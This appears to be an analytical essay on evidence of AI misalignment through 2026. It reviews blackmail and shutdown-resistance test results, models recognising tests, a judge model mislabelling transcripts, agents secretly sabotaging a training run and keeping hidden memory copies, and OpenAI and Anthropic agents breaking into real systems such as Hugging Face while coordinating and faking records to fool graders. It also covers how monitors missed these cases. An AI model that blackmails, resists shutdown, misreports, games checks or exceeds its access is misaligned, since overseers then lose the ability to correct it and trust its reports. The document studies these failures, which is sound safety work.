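Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could read company email and act without approval, according to VentureBeat. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that a manager called Kyle is having an affair and is going to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and models from other companies did so nearly as often.

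In other scenarios, the model could leak confidential documents, or let the manager die by cancelling an emergency call when he was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. News Ghana reports that the models cancelled the call, which would have saved him, about 60% of the time on average.

The scenes closely resemble *2001*, where HAL also learns of a plan to disconnect it and cuts off people's life support. Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) suggests that real AI may be even harder to shut down than HAL. Anthropic's test can't show that, because it records what a model attempts, and a threatening email would not have stopped anyone from shutting the model down, whereas HAL could lock Bowman out of the ship.

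In one variant of the test, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail, which is harder to explain as eagerness to complete a task. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others did not believe the replacement shared their priorities. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. A reader raised this variant as an objection to Rajamanoharan and Nanda.

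The obvious weakness of these experiments is that they were staged. Fortune (2025) notes that they left the models few options. The affair also looks like a detail planted for the model to use. The researchers had tuned their prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 96% blackmail rate doesn't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the behaviour was not a quirk of one company's training, because the same prompts worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes one of the researchers as surprised by this.

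In Lawfare, the legal scholar Peter Salib took the study as a serious warning because essentially every model had attempted at least some of these crimes to avoid replacement. His reading is fair as a description of what those models could do.

### The same test on models of 2026

*From 8B to frontier* (2026), a study funded by BlueDot Impact, repeated the test on 22 models, with 100 runs for each version. The table compares its results with the 2025 rates that iAfrica lists.

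| Developer | 2025 study | Blackmail rate | 2026 repetition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

The two studies are not perfectly comparable, since GPT-4.1 got a different score in the repetition, 91%. But that difference is too small to explain a fall from 96% to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI largely eliminated the behaviour on this test within about a year, while the Google and DeepSeek models did as badly as their predecessors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

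Instructions greatly reduced harmful behaviour in some models. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 91% to 71% when the researchers told it that a compliance team would review its actions, and to 9% when they told it not to jeopardise human safety. The safety instruction cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's blackmail rate only from 99% to 64%, but it cut the rate at which the model let the manager die from 91% to about 12%. Good behaviour in one scenario did not reliably predict good behaviour in others. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone, yet it leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

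In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic changed Claude. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and they think that when the model acted alone with tools, it treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

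Their obvious remedy was to train on thousands of similar scenes in which the AI does the right thing, but this lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues saw a similar benefit in small models.

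Training a model on scenes like those in the test can improve its test results without fixing its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost stopped blackmailing, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic used this method only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

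OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar improvement on another test, which the company built after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

### Models that suspect a test

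OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A model that blackmailed people 3% of the time would still get through 100 runs without a single case about one time in twenty:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

More runs would solve that problem, but they would not help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. In the 2025 study, Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed that researchers were testing it and told them so. In the 2026 repetition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scene as a test in all 100 runs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2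 Astra, its November model, also describes more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning is not enough to rule this out. To check for this, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside the network, suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents being in a test, then reran the original blackmail scene. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

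So recognising the test explains some of Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. But 7% is far below Opus 4's 96%, which suggests that most of the improvement was real, unless the researchers suppressed only part of the model's awareness. This is the most useful result on this problem because the researchers changed the model's recognition of the test directly, instead of comparing runs that might differ in other ways.

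Suspicion of a test can also make a model more likely to resist shutdown. In the DeepMind experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 89% of those where the researchers had told it to accept one. The researchers compared the scene to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and a player naturally assumes that the puzzle is to get around this. Awareness of a test therefore probably made the blackmail rates too low and the shutdown-resistance rates too high, so one correction won't work for both.

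### Preferences a model brings with it

A language model normally starts each run afresh, in a role and often with a goal that the researchers wrote for it, so even a high rate of bad behaviour may reveal only how it plays that role. A person who blackmails a colleague to keep a job, by contrast, will still want the job the next day. To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would need evidence that it favours the same outcome when nobody has asked it to.

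Some experiments test whether AI systems will protect other AIs from being shut down. In a study from Stuttgart and Oxford, researchers told agents to supervise another system and shut it down if necessary. The agents tried to obstruct the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian news report. One agent likened shutting the other system down to murder. Researchers at the University of California found similar behaviour, which they call "peer preservation". They suggest that the models may be imitating the human instinct to protect others (Fortune, 2026). Whatever the motive, this behaviour is a problem for operators who rely on one AI to shut down another.

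Lynch and colleagues looked for similar failures in simulated AI research. In one simulation, a research agent objects to a training run that it thinks would stop another model from withdrawing its consent, and the project's leaders overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run anyway in 19 of 20 tries and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the run openly. In another simulation, Gemini had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully but saved a copy of its memory, then secretly kept a second copy after its operator told it to remove the first. The rates are a poor basis for ranking models because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the training-run simulation mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

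Their most careful experiment concerns AI judges, which companies use to grade other models. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction. It plainly had not, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied what they told the judge about how they would use its answer. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview, over 90 answers each:

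| What the judge heard | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" labels will train future models not to refuse like this | 86% |
| Nothing about the effect of either label | 28% |
| "Compliant" labels will train future models not to behave like this | 17% |

The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. Nobody had given the judge the goal of protecting such refusals. That preference came from its training, and the judge misreported what it had read to act on it. This is better evidence of a lasting goal than any of the blackmail results. It resembles Bostrom's prediction that an AI will protect its goals from change, except that the judge was protecting the values of future models.

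Given the same warning, judges from other developers gave wrong labels in only 1% to 14% of cases. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, and other judges might give false labels for other causes. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, mainly because the model then declined to give a label. Keeping the original definition but adding an explicit option to abstain cut them to 4%. Declining is a much safer way to object because the people running the system can see it.

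Many people would sympathise with a judge that wants future AIs to refuse to help with mass surveillance, but its developers could not rely on it to check their models. Chan and colleagues feared that a misaligned AI would corrupt its successors. These experiments show two parts of such a failure, an agent that secretly spoils a training run and a judge that covers for behaviour it approves of, though Lynch and colleagues have seen them only separately and only in simulations.

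## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

The managers, emails and research projects in the laboratory tests were fictional. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations while the companies were testing the agents' hacking ability. Nobody had designed the situations to tempt the agents, so these incidents are better evidence than staged tests of how agents behave when something goes wrong. But researchers can't rerun the incidents exactly, and the two companies controlled most of what outsiders could see.

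### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. Each agent got a target program with a known flaw and was told to use only that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access or any permitted way to contact one another. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on its products. It had not told any agent to interact with Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

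Two accounts of what happened next appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Many had impossible tasks, because the known flaw in their target was not enough to extract the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets unintentionally have this problem. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had given up on the intended solution asked for ideas in an internal service that many agents shared. Others found the request and answered. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about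 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

Within hours the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task without attacking its target, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

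The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited helpers, claimed ownership of shared files and vetoed one another's plans. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but would help the others learn about the grader. One volunteer got permission only on the condition that it accepted "permadeath". The agents also squabbled, overwrote each other's work and made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong.

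The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for records there that would reveal how the grader worked. On 11 July they got past the platform's defences, and hundreds of them dropped other work to join the attack. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part. That percentage understates how readily they joined, because the 1,200 includes agents that were not active at the time. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

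Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

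Around 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the grader, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records, though the investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but it agrees that worry about the grader kept many agents working days after they had the right flag.

The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. A few refused, including one that called the project "clearly infrastructure hacking". In all the transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a person,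 and none of them did.

### How people found out, and what it cost

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 12 May, during training, agents first used the shared service to leave one another messages. In late May, an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. The security team rebuilt it, wiping the message board without realizing what it was, and the tests resumed.

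Fortune (2026) listed among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a group of research computers. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It then notified Hugging Face and published the news on 21 July.

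The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used accounts at four other online services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. Hugging Face replaced its compromised credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

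OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden answers, and the training then rewarded this. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and thinks the habit of teamwork spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. It had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on this test. It later tried its newer monitoring system on the records and found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test built to recreate the problem, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

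These findings are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests with hindsight. The independent investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, and the researchers didn't have time to read them, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol, and all or nearly all of the rest were copies of the internal research model. Sol made mistakes a careful person would not have made, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

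The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 contained actions that the agents had faked to test a way of deceiving the grader. The investigators saw only small and obvious fakes, and the agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool an automatic check, not a person. Still, the investigators had to rely on AI to read records that other AI agents had altered.

### Other cases at OpenAI

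In another incident, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in September that it had not disclosed the incident, and promised rules on when it would publish such cases.

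On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed a case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model for long tasks had taken unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model from its staff, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring.

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also found a smaller case of cheating. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software package used a previously unknown weakness in its testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. The agent asked itself whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

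### Anthropic's four cases

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

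All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by one outside company. Claude had to find a hidden flag in a fictional organisation's network. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept saying it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
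| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Stopped when it realised that the internet was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Preliminary review only; no worse than the others |

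Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It also told Congress that they came from an incorrect set-up, not misaligned goals, but later retreated from that statement, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of what it believed.

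The new assessment rests on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude, correctly, that the system was real.

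Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*. The other fault it names is *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the four incidents, it found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. These findings are much milder than OpenAI's. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, and the internal model may have stopped only by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

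Opus 4.7 is the most reassuring of the three models that Anthropic studied closely, because it went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted only after writing that the scene was simulated, which was true.

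These findings do not cover an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access for a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was still analysing that case.

### Many copies, unlike HAL

None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the runs and deactivated the main research model. There was no intelligence explosion either, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to redesign themselves or build a successor.

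But Omohundro's chess robot was only trying to win at chess, and the agents did pursue some of the means he and Bostrom predicted. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in the sample sought credentials or computing resources that might be useful later. The agents did not act as if they valued their own survival, though. Several ended their own runs for the benefit of the group, which fits Bostrom's remark that an agent with many copies may care little about any one of them. Those that volunteered may also have had little to lose, since many of them thought the grader would fail them anyway.

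Most of OpenAI's agents were copies of one model, and unlike HAL's twin on Earth, they joined the plan instead of exposing it. Bowman could not read HAL's mind, but anyone who opened the agents' message board could have read much of it. However, nobody responsible for the tests was looking, and the agents worked much faster than people do. HAL already controlled the ship, whereas OpenAI had tried to give its agents almost no access, and they obtained more themselves.

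Shutting the agents down worked whenever somebody tried it, but people were slow to find out that it was needed. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for 68 days before the alert on 19 July, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, long after the run had ended by itself. These delays matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a dangerous system would fail in small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. The agents failed early, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the damage was limited. But an early failure protects people only if somebody who can stop the work hears about it, and in May that didn't happen. OpenAI has since made its monitors page staff directly. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

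### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the danger from the company's own models, including whether a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe from inside the company. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm without somebody noticing, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It also argues that if a model did have such a flaw, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

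METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards or in the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

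The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut parts of it, but did neither. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has some reason to be gentle, so the criticisms probably deserve more weight than the agreement.

An AI system will cause a catastrophe only if it has the ability and the inclination, and gets past whatever would stop it. If we are sure that one of these conditions isn't met, we can be less sure about the others. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan without being caught is fairly safe even if its aims are bad and its monitors are poor. Once it can, safety depends entirely on its aims and the monitors, and METR was much less confident about those.

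Limits on ability are also the reassurance that will go out of date soonest. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it grows by about two-thirds in the 97 days between mid-July and the publication of METR's review. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one newer model in August or September and another in September or October, so the review already lagged the company's best systems when it came out. If AI research ran ten times as fast, the time horizon would double more than seven times in those 97 days, growing about 170-fold. Time horizon does not measure the ability to cause a catastrophe, and some catastrophes would need physical work that better software can't speed up. But a review that took three months would then describe systems far behind the newest ones.

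Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case better monitoring would already have to be in place. The Mythos 5 incident shows how monitoring could fail. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Tests before release had also not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic says that alignment and security must mature faster than abilities advance, which is one reason it gives for supporting a coordinated slowdown.
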